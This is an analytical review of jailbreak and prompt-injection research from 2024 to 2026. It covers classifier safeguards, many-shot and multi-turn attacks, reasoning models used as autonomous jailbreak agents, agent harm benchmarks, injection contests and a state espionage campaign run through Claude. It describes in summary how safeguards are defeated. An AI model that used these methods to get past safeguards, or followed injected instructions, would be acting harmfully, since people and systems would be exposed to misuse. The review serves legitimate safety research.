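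| | Prototype | Revised version, early 2025 | Successor, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time people spent attacking it | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours | About 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One | None |
| Harmless requests refused | Too many for use | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 0.05% of real traffic |
| Added computing | Too much for use | 23.7% | About 1% |

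The fall in cost matters because a company may be tempted to do without an expensive filter. Finding no universal jailbreak in the successor is weaker evidence than it looks, because attackers spent less than half as long on it as on the revised version. All the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the protected model, although it paid outsiders to attack the classifiers.

### How long an expert needs

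The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures effort more directly. Its staff pose as attackers and record how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that by December 2025 they had found one in every system whose safeguards they had tested. It also says that the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, which largely rebuts the objection that such answers are often useless.

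The institute's best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second. Xander Davies, who works on these tests, gave two further comparisons in a talk that month. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls time a "pretty rough metric", so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

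| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| The subject, on a single model | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| The developer, among recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the first comparison as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That wording is too broad, because the result covers only two systems, which the institute does not name, and one subject, which is among the most heavily defended. On the same measure, someone free to choose the subject could still have jailbroken a well-guarded model in 10 minutes.

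The two times also measure different work, because the expert found and applied a public jailbreak for the first system but had to invent one for the second. The 10 minutes exclude the time the original inventor spent, so the difficulty of inventing a jailbreak may have risen by much less than a factor of 40. For an ordinary user who can only copy prompts, though, the difficulty rose by more than that, because such a user could have broken the first system but not the second, at least until an expert published the new method.

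The institute's testers had also improved. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. An attacker with the skills of 2023 might have needed far longer than seven hours, or failed. The institute expects that a novice would likewise need far longer or fail.

The team had tested Anthropic's classifiers, among other defences, and Davies says it found attacks on them and helped to fix them. In the public challenge, hundreds of people took thousands of hours to produce one universal jailbreak. The contrast suggests that skill makes an enormous difference, but the comparison is loose, because the institute doesn't say how long its attacks on Anthropic's system took and may have had better access than the public.

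Davies and his colleagues attribute the progress mainly to the money and staff time that companies spent on safeguards for particular subjects, which explains why it is uneven. A company can train a separate filter for biological weapons fairly precisely, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for the most dangerous details. Fraud or harassment is harder to separate from ordinary writing. The institute also found that a model answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak, even within subjects that companies claimed to guard.

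Open-weight models have gained least from these defences, because users can switch off any filter and the developer can't patch copies already downloaded. The institute still thinks strong safeguards on the best commercial models are worth having. Other developers usually match a new ability within months, but a delay before criminals can use it cheaply gives governments and potential victims time to prepare.

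Some tricks that worked in 2022 rarely work now. The technology journalist Eva Wolfangel told the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk that presenting a forbidden question as research for a novel hardly works any more. She added that every chatbot had been cracked.

Some products have weak safeguards even for biology. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts described detailed answers from several widely available chatbots, including some answers obtained with known jailbreaks. One expert compared the protections to a "flimsy wooden fence". The companies replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. The experts picked their best examples and gave no success rates, so their account does not show how hard such answers were to get.

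### Cisco's tests and the figure of 88%

News reports in July 2026 were much bleaker. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, put a success rate of 88% in the headline. The story drew on a Wall Street Journal investigation in which researchers at the network company Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtained information about biological weapons. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* describes the same test but gives no success rate.

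The 88% almost certainly comes from a different test, which Cisco had published on 27 May. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models on a broad range of subjects, including hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made a total of 6,986 attacks over several turns, in which the attacker could react to the model's answers. The highest success rate was 88.30%, against a version of xAI's Grok, which neither news story lists among the chatbots in the bioweapon test.

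| Model | Single prompts | Attacks over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

These rates are for the models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product. They omit the most important layer of defence at a company such as Anthropic, which relies heavily on classifiers outside the model. The rates are some evidence about safety training, but much weaker evidence of how a public chatbot would have responded.

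The report's weakest point is how it judges success. Each attack has a yes-or-no label for whether the attacker reached the goal. Conley and Chang took these labels from existing data without rechecking them, and they don't explain how much of the labelling was done by people and how much by programs. Success rates depend heavily on the judge, so the percentages are hard to interpret without that information. Conley and Chang also warn against reading the rates as a measure of actual harm.

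The report also counts attacks rather than conversations. The average conversation contained about 4.8 attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack could be higher than the rates in the table. Cisco chose many of its prompts because they were known to be difficult for models, which raises the rates.

Success rates varied greatly by subject. Attacks succeeded 61.33% of the time for requests about murder and 3.70% for bomb threats, but these figures come from only 75 and 54 attacks across all 15 models. Five attacks per model are far too few to rank the models on a subject.

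Conley and Chang stress that persistence helps attackers, and the results for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models agree with that. But all three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-prompt ones. If both tests had made the same requests, an attacker who could keep trying should have done at least as well as one with a single prompt. The two sets of prompts therefore probably differ in difficulty, which may also explain some of the gap for the other models.

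An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found that attacks over several turns succeeded up to 92.78% of the time, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. The worst commercial model was about as easy to jailbreak as the worst open one, while the best commercial models resisted roughly nine attacks in ten. Cisco sells products that protect AI applications, so it benefits from alarming figures, but the UK institute found a similar spread between models using a different method.

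Amy Chang, who heads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough. Her tests support that claim, but they didn't record how much skill or time the attacks took, so they can't show whether jailbreaks had become harder to find since 2023.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with what it called its strongest safeguards so far. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was open to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

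Anthropic's own accounts suggest that a jailbreak prompted the order. Its statement of 12 June, quoted in Willison (2026), says that the order gave no details, but that Anthropic understood the concern to be a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor software flaws. Anthropic knew more by the end of the month. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability.

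Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models on the market. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. Anthropic also says government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but Anthropic had added a new classifier by then, so the decision doesn't show that officials thought the original worry was mistaken.

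The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also stops more harmless requests during routine programming.

The way Anthropic sets its filters makes jailbreak counts harder to interpret. The company says it blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous one has to look very safe to get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than ever before. A user who gets an answer to one of these probably harmless requests has jailbroken the model, in the sense that the developer had set it to refuse, but may have learned nothing dangerous. A company that widens its margin can therefore expect more reports of jailbreaks even as the serious ones become rarer.

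For this reason, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. It scores a jailbreak on how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work a person must do to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. An attack success rate measures none of these directly. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion because it added little to what existing tools allow.

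On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it expected some jailbreaks to turn up and thought a fully robust model was probably impossible. A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator has since claimed to have shown that the model is insecure, and says he published its system prompt of about 120,000 characters. According to Deutschlandfunk, Anthropic denied this, and the broadcaster mentions no independent check. Even a genuine system prompt would show only that the model had revealed its instructions, not that it had answered questions about weapons.

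### What the safeguards cost ordinary users

The refusal rates that Anthropic published for its classifiers give too favourable a picture of Fable 5. When the company launched the model, it blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests indicated the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and that a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

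So people who asked about a laboratory result or a school topic got a weaker model because of what a very small number of others might ask. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it on new examples generated from those rules. The number of biology questions that went to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules stayed blocked, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

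Such blocks can also cause harm. Digital Trends relays a report that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working on a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. According to the same report, OpenAI's executives had been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions for this reason, and the company relied partly on closing the accounts of people who asked for dangerous help.

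The companies can also reduce wrongful refusals by allowing requests they used to prohibit. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the safeguards of the next version, released in September 2026, block 60% fewer harmless requests in cybersecurity. Part of the improvement comes from a rule change that lets users have the model look for software vulnerabilities, but not write code to exploit them. In June, getting Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities counted as a jailbreak.

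## Model capability and jailbreaks, 2024 to 2026

The capability claim is that more capable models can be attacked in more ways and are better at attacking other models. The evidence from 2023 was mixed on both points. GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 to Base64 attacks but less vulnerable to familiar role-play attacks. PAIR, the jailbreak-writing program, worked better with a small open model as the attacker than with GPT-3.5. From 2024 on, researchers had many more models to compare, and some researchers could change a model's size or reasoning time while keeping everything else the same.

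### Many-shot jailbreaking

At the start of 2023, a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, was usually about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. Within about a year, some models could take in several novels. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied how an attacker could use the extra room. They filled the prompt with invented exchanges, up to hundreds of them, in which an assistant answered harmful questions, and put the real question at the end. The attack worked on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other leading models of the time.

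The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The more examples the prompt contained, the more likely a harmful answer became, and the increase followed a power law. In simplified form,

−log *p* = *C* × *n*^(−*a*)

where *p* is the probability of the harmful answer, *n* is the number of examples, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and the subject. Take *C* = 8 and *a* = 0.5 as an illustration. With one example the harmful answer has a probability of about 0.03%, with 16 examples 14%, and with 256 examples 61%. An attacker with a short context window would have seen almost nothing happen.

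Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, reports that learning harmless tasks from examples follows curves similar to the attack's, and that the attack often needed a shorter prompt on larger models, probably because they are better at in-context learning. This is the best support for the first half of the capability claim since the Base64 result. The attack exploited in-context learning, which also made larger models more useful, so a developer could not simply remove it.

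Anthropic's researchers tried two kinds of defense. According to Rylan Schaeffer, who worked on the study, further training against the attack only raised the number of examples an attacker needed and did not change the curve's shape. In the illustration above, if *C* doubled, the attacker would need four times as many examples, which is little protection if the context window keeps growing. Modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

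*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduces the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. But by January 2025 the attack had become much less effective against OpenAI's newest models. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tried it on o1-preview and o1-mini and succeeded less than 5% of the time on a standard set of harmful requests. When they reworded the requests, the rate rose to as much as 25%, though they considered many of those answers borderline.

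### Does size alone protect a model?

Larger models might still be safer against attacks other than many-shot jailbreaking. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) by attacking two families of open models. They used ten Pythia models, with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. In most of the tests, the model sorted texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, and an attack succeeded if adding a few tokens changed a correct answer into a wrong one. Sorting texts is quite different from refusing a request in a chat, but it makes clear whether an attack worked.

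Among models without safety training, larger ones were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, a suffix search with GCG, the gradient-based method from 2023, succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, one model was easier to attack than another, even though it had more than 50 times as many parameters. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model, describes its results as consistent with these findings.

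Howe and colleagues then trained the models against the attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, though each example took more computing. They also coped better when the attacker moved the extra tokens from the very end of the text to near the end. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Size may therefore help a model get more out of safety training but do little by itself. This fits the one test with harmful requests, which used Qwen2.5 chat models that had already had safety training and found the larger ones consistently harder to jailbreak.

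Howe and colleagues also found that when the defender put more computing into this training, the attacker could keep succeeding 2% of the time by increasing its own computing by a smaller factor. This held at every model size they studied. If the attacker's computing grew with the square root of the defender's, for instance, a hundredfold increase in defence would require only a tenfold increase in attack. But larger models took more computing to attack to begin with, and the researchers think that sufficiently large models might eventually take more computing to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from one kind of training and mostly from classifiers, so this is a weak basis for predicting how chatbots will fare.

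### More time to reason

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer. A developer can let a model write more steps without changing its weights, so Zaremba and colleagues could test whether more reasoning makes the same model harder to attack. They did not train it against the attacks.

In their cleanest tests, the prompt contained a sum and a marked passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. In a test of indirect prompt injection through a web page, it also fell to zero in most settings.

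For the times-seven goal, the attack's success rate rose and then fell as the model did more reasoning. With very little reasoning, the attack failed, apparently because the model couldn't work out what the planted text meant. With somewhat more, the model understood the text and the attack began to work. With more still, the model solved the original sum and ignored the planted text. Greater ability can therefore make a model more or less vulnerable to the same attack, depending on how capable it was to begin with. The initial rise resembles the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with Base64 attacks.

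Results on harmful requests were less consistent. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the most harmful tenth of the answers to each request. By this measure, the model became safer almost steadily as it reasoned longer. They then had a language model rewrite each request up to 25 times based on the earlier answers, much as PAIR does. This attack succeeded within a few attempts no matter how long the target reasoned.

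OpenAI's researchers attribute this to the grading. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent from a request. OpenAI might allow an answer to the reworded request, but the grader still compared that answer with the original. By that account, some of the successes weren't jailbreaks. The explanation suits OpenAI, but it is plausible. It also points to a limit of more reasoning, which can help a model apply a rule but can't settle what a vague rule permits.

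In another test, 40 people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level and tried each prompt at the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from the other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

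Going from the least to the most reasoning about doubled the work needed for a successful attack. That is a useful gain, but far short of the near-zero attack success rates in arithmetic. With 20 successes per level, the differences between the middle levels mean little.

Later work narrowed the conditions under which reasoning helps. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only when attackers could not access the intermediate steps. When they could, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds most to models that are already fairly robust, so it is a poor substitute for safety training. Fortune (2025) described an attack that used a model's own reasoning steps to get past its safeguards and succeeded more than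 80% of the time in some tests on major commercial models.

### A 2026 test of mismatched generalisation

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested whether gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, still had the gap between ability and safety training that Wei and colleagues described in 2023. OpenAI had trained the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and to reason about safety before answering. The researchers combined three familiar jailbreak techniques because they hypothesized that the model had learned to resist each one alone but not all three together.

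They report that the success rate rose from 14.3% with a single technique to 71.4% with all three. The evidence is weaker than such precise percentages suggest. They wrote 70 prompts, ten for each of seven subjects, but the two percentages match exactly one subject in seven and five in seven. They give a result for only one of the three techniques on its own, and one pair worked as well as all three. They attribute the result to an overload of the model's reasoning, but they did not measure its reasoning.

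The researchers work for a security company and tested one fairly small model without an external filter. Their result is consistent with the 2023 argument and shows that a model trained to reason about safety can still have such gaps. It doesn't show that the gap grows with capability, because that would require comparing at least two models.

There is also some evidence that the gap is easier to close than the variety of jailbreaks suggests. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, compared the numbers that models compute internally while reading different families of jailbreak. Families that looked unrelated as text overlapped a good deal in these numbers. Safety training needed fewer examples when the researchers chose them to cover the internal differences instead of the differences in wording. Developers may not have to anticipate every jailbreak,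 as long as different jailbreaks have similar effects inside the model.

### Reasoning models that attack other models

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models a written instruction to jailbreak another model, then let them plan and carry out a ten-turn conversation on their own. Unlike the targets in PAIR, these targets had the whole conversation in context, so the attacker could build up to a request gradually. The study later appeared in *Nature Communications*.

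The researchers wrote 70 harmful requests on seven subjects and had three language models score every answer from 0 to 5. They counted only answers that scored 5, the score for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. When asked directly, even the most compliant target model received a 5 on only three of the 70 requests.

The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top-scoring answer in at least one of the 36 pairings of four attackers with nine targets. It is not the chance that a single attack works. Results for individual targets are more informative, though they still combine the four attackers.

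| Target | Requests with a top-scoring answer | Share of the 70 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 61% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 3% |

The attack was powerful, but its success varied widely among targets. DeepSeek-V3 was about 30 times as likely as Claude 4 Sonnet to give in to a request, although both were on the market at the same time. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, resisted better than Google's newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Differences in developers' safety work probably explain more of this variation than differences in the models' ability.

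The attacking models differed almost as much. For 90% of the requests, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target. The figure was 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13% for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 often revealed its plan in the conversation, or lost track of its role and began steering the conversation towards safe subjects. DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop once it had succeeded, partly because its own safety training took effect.

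Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each new generation of models gets better at breaking the safeguards of others. Their experiment can't establish such a trend, because all four attackers were reasoning models from about the same time and the researchers didn't test a weaker or older model in the same role. They did show that an attacker now has to supply very little. PAIR needed a program that coordinated three models, whereas here an ordinary commercial model carried out the attacks from one page of instructions, though the researchers had tuned that page in extensive trials. They could not check whether all the answers were accurate.

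### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) compared strong and weak attackers in a much larger experiment, reported in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attackers with 29 targets. They used four automated methods, including PAIR and Tree of Attacks, and gave each up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. Before the tests, they removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals would not make the attacks weaker.

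The researchers measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score, with a correlation given as above 0.88 in one passage of the study and above 0.84 in another. Scores in subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores in the natural sciences. The researchers suspect that persuasion matters, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure it.

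Targets showed the opposite pattern. The higher a target's score, the less often even its most successful attacker got through, and success fell quickly once the target outscored the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues therefore express the result in terms of the gap between the two. If *A* is the attacker's score as a fraction and *T* the target's, the gap is

*d* = log(*A* / (1 − *A*)) − log(*T* / (1 − *T*))

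which is zero when they are equal and positive when the attacker is stronger. For each target they fitted the attack success rate *S* with

log(*S* / (1 − *S*)) = *kd* + *b*

This gives an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat when one side is far more capable and steep in between. The typical values were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, so an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests.

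To forecast how human testers will fare, the researchers assumed that a person would score 89.8% on the exam and stay at that level while models improved. With the typical values, the formula gives the following rates.

| Target's exam score | Gap | Predicted success of a human attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.69 | 89% |
| 80% | 0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 2% |

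If this forecast is right, people would gradually lose the ability to jailbreak the best models by talking to them, and companies would need to use other models to test them. The same curve implies that a chatbot left in service unchanged would become easier to jailbreak, because its score is fixed while anyone can download a stronger open model each year and use it as the attacker.

As the capability claim predicts, Panfilov and colleagues found that better models were better attackers once nothing stopped them from attacking. But better models were also harder to jailbreak, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. The researchers can't say how much of that resistance comes from ability and how much from extra safety training, because companies don't publish how much they spend on safety training.

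The three sizes of Llama 2 that the researchers tested, and the smallest Llama 3, resisted attacks far better than their exam scores would predict. The curve for target models fits well only without these four models. Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless questions too, and Meta appears to have trained Llama 3 against attacks of this kind. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Meta's newer models were more capable than Llama 2, but some were easier to jailbreak.

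The forecast about people is more doubtful than the curve. The attackers were programs that imitate some human tactics, and the strongest scored only about 62%. A person can spend hours on a model, reuse a trick from one request to the next and get help from other models. At the end of 2025, experts at the UK AI Security Institute were still finding a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. Near the top of an exam, a few questions also make a large difference to the gap, and it's far from clear that those questions measure anything relevant to refusing a request.

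Special training can also make a weak attacker strong. *MASTERKEY* showed this in 2023 with a version of Vicuna that outdid GPT-4 at rewriting jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey since updated, cites attackers with only a billion parameters that learned to jailbreak much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that an exam score would not capture this improvement, but note that attackers trained on one target often do poorly against newer ones.

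### Why the years are hard to compare

None of these studies directly measures whether a chatbot from 2026 is easier to jailbreak than one from 2023. PAIR got a version of GPT-4 to answer 48% of 100 requests, and the four reasoning models got GPT-4o to answer 61% of 70. The difference does not show that OpenAI's models became more vulnerable, because the second test used different requests, longer conversations, several attackers and a stricter standard for success. Hagendorff and colleagues decline to compare their rates with anyone else's because of that stricter standard.

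Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of safety benchmarks as evidence that models trained with more computing were less robust to jailbreaks, but Panfilov and colleagues cite the same analysis as evidence that more capable models were harder to jailbreak. They may be referring to different parts of it, since the result can depend on the kind of attack.

A fair comparison of an old and a new model would run the best current attacks on both, with the same requests, judge and budget. Outsiders can no longer do this for GPT-4, the most studied chatbot of 2023, because OpenAI withdrew it from its API in October 2026. They can still try the attacks of 2023 on newer models, but that comparison favours the newer models because their developers have had years to train against those attacks.

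Even a fair test would not settle the capability claim, because GPT-4's successors differ from it in ability, safety training and external filters all at once. Open-weight models are better suited to testing it. The Llama 2 weights released in July 2023 have not changed, and anyone with a copy can attack the model with the methods of 2026, or retrain it to see how much of its resistance came from safety training.

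## Tool access and the damage done by jailbreaks, 2024 to 2026

Someone who jailbroke a chatbot in early 2023 usually got text that a person still had to act on. By 2024, developers could connect the leading models to tools and run them as agents, which repeatedly call a tool, read the result and choose the next step. According to the damage claim, a successful attack on such a system will do more harm than one on a plain chatbot. The claim would be wrong if jailbreaks left models too confused to finish a multi-step task.

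### Jailbroken agents in AgentHarm

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, tested whether a jailbroken agent can still complete tasks. They wrote 110 malicious tasks on 11 subjects, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, then varied the level of detail and the hints to make 440 versions. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a passport by email. The tools imitated real ones, so the search returned invented websites and the email tool sent nothing.

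Each task required two to eight tools, usually in a particular order. The researchers wrote a checklist for each task, for example whether the agent had emailed the right address, and gave partial credit. A language model judged only narrow points, such as whether the email asked for a passport, which avoids many of the problems with judges that score whole answers. Each task also had a harmless counterpart, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, to show how well the agent worked when it had no reason to refuse.

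The jailbreak was a template that Andriushchenko had helped develop for chatbots, with small changes for tool use. Every model got the same template and one attempt per task.

| Model | Harm score, direct request | Tasks refused | Harm score with jailbreak | Tasks refused with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
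| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0% |

Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted about half of the tasks and Mistral Large 2 attempted nearly all of them. The researchers suspect that safety training designed for conversations does not fully carry over to tool use, which would be another case of mismatched generalisation.

Souly had earlier found that many jailbreaks make a chatbot's answers worse. This one hardly did. On the tasks it didn't refuse, jailbroken GPT-4o scored 84.2%, compared with 89.9% on the harmless versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% and 82%. (GPT-4o's overall score follows from this, since it attempted 86.4% of the tasks and got 84.2% of the points on them, which makes 72.7%.)

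More capable models also did more harm once they complied. GPT-3.5 often invented the details a tool needed, called tools in the wrong order, or sent one message when the task called for several. GPT-4o made fewer of these mistakes and recovered from more of them. But its safety training sometimes took effect mid-task, so it might post a message discouraging self-harm when told to encourage it.

When the researchers added an instruction to refuse harmful tasks, the jailbroken GPT-4o's score fell from 72.7% to 9.5% and Claude's from 68.7% to 29.4%, while Mistral's barely changed. They had not adapted the jailbreak template to the new instruction, so a persistent attacker could probably raise the lowered scores somewhat.

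Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the tasks as relatively easy and the scores as a proxy for harm. Actual harm would depend on circumstances such as whether a forger is a swindler or a police officer, and whether a bank stops a suspicious payment. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reused the AgentHarm tasks and found that agents still completed more of them when the requests were placed in certain scenarios. It also measured unsafe actions separately, because an agent can do harm without finishing the task.

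### Contests with thousands of attackers

In AgentHarm, the user is the attacker and the template is fixed. In a larger experiment in spring 2025, members of the public tried both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection on agents. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran the month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute, and the sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results.

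The organisers of a jailbreaking competition built 44 scenarios with simulated tools and written rules. In one, an assistant with access to medical records must not show a user another patient's file. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight developers for a share of $171,800 in prize money. They made about 1.8 million attempts, caused more than 62,000 rule violations, and succeeded repeatedly against every model.

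| What the attacker wanted | Direct attack in the chat | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| A harmful goal adopted over the rules | 7.0% | no figure |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones, and almost nine times as often for prohibited actions. This fits Willison's 2023 view that injections were the greater danger for models with tools. The gap may be partly due to the scenarios, though, since the two kinds of attack did not always have the same targets.

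The rates in the table seem not to match the totals, because dividing 62,000 violations by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, while the organisers report an overall success rate of 12.7%. They calculated that rate per user session, and a session could presumably include several attempts. The total itself may also be somewhat too high. Programs made the first decision on each attack, and contestants could appeal to human experts. They had every reason to appeal rejections but none to appeal when a program wrongly accepted an attack.

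The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attack per scenario caused violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks per scenario brought most models close to 100%. Because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked, these figures show how far old attacks can be reused but give little indication of how hard it is to invent new ones.

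More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on tests of ability, but it was not correspondingly better at resisting attacks. Panfilov and colleagues had found a clearer link between ability and resistance, but they used automated attackers.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a later contest in which 464 people had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer. They succeeded in 8,648 of 272,000 attempts, or about 3.2%. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. These rates are far below the 27.1% of 2025, but the later contest had a stricter standard and used different models and scenarios, so the drop doesn't show that agents had become safer. The results do show that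 some attacks could succeed without giving the user any reason to suspect them.

In December 2026, Gray Swan started publishing regular independent test results. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the lowest rate, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A Google model had been the most vulnerable in the previous comparison, which suggests that a developer can improve a good deal. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may have to add its own protection.

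### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Nobody lost anything in these contests. The best-known real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the attacks succeeded.

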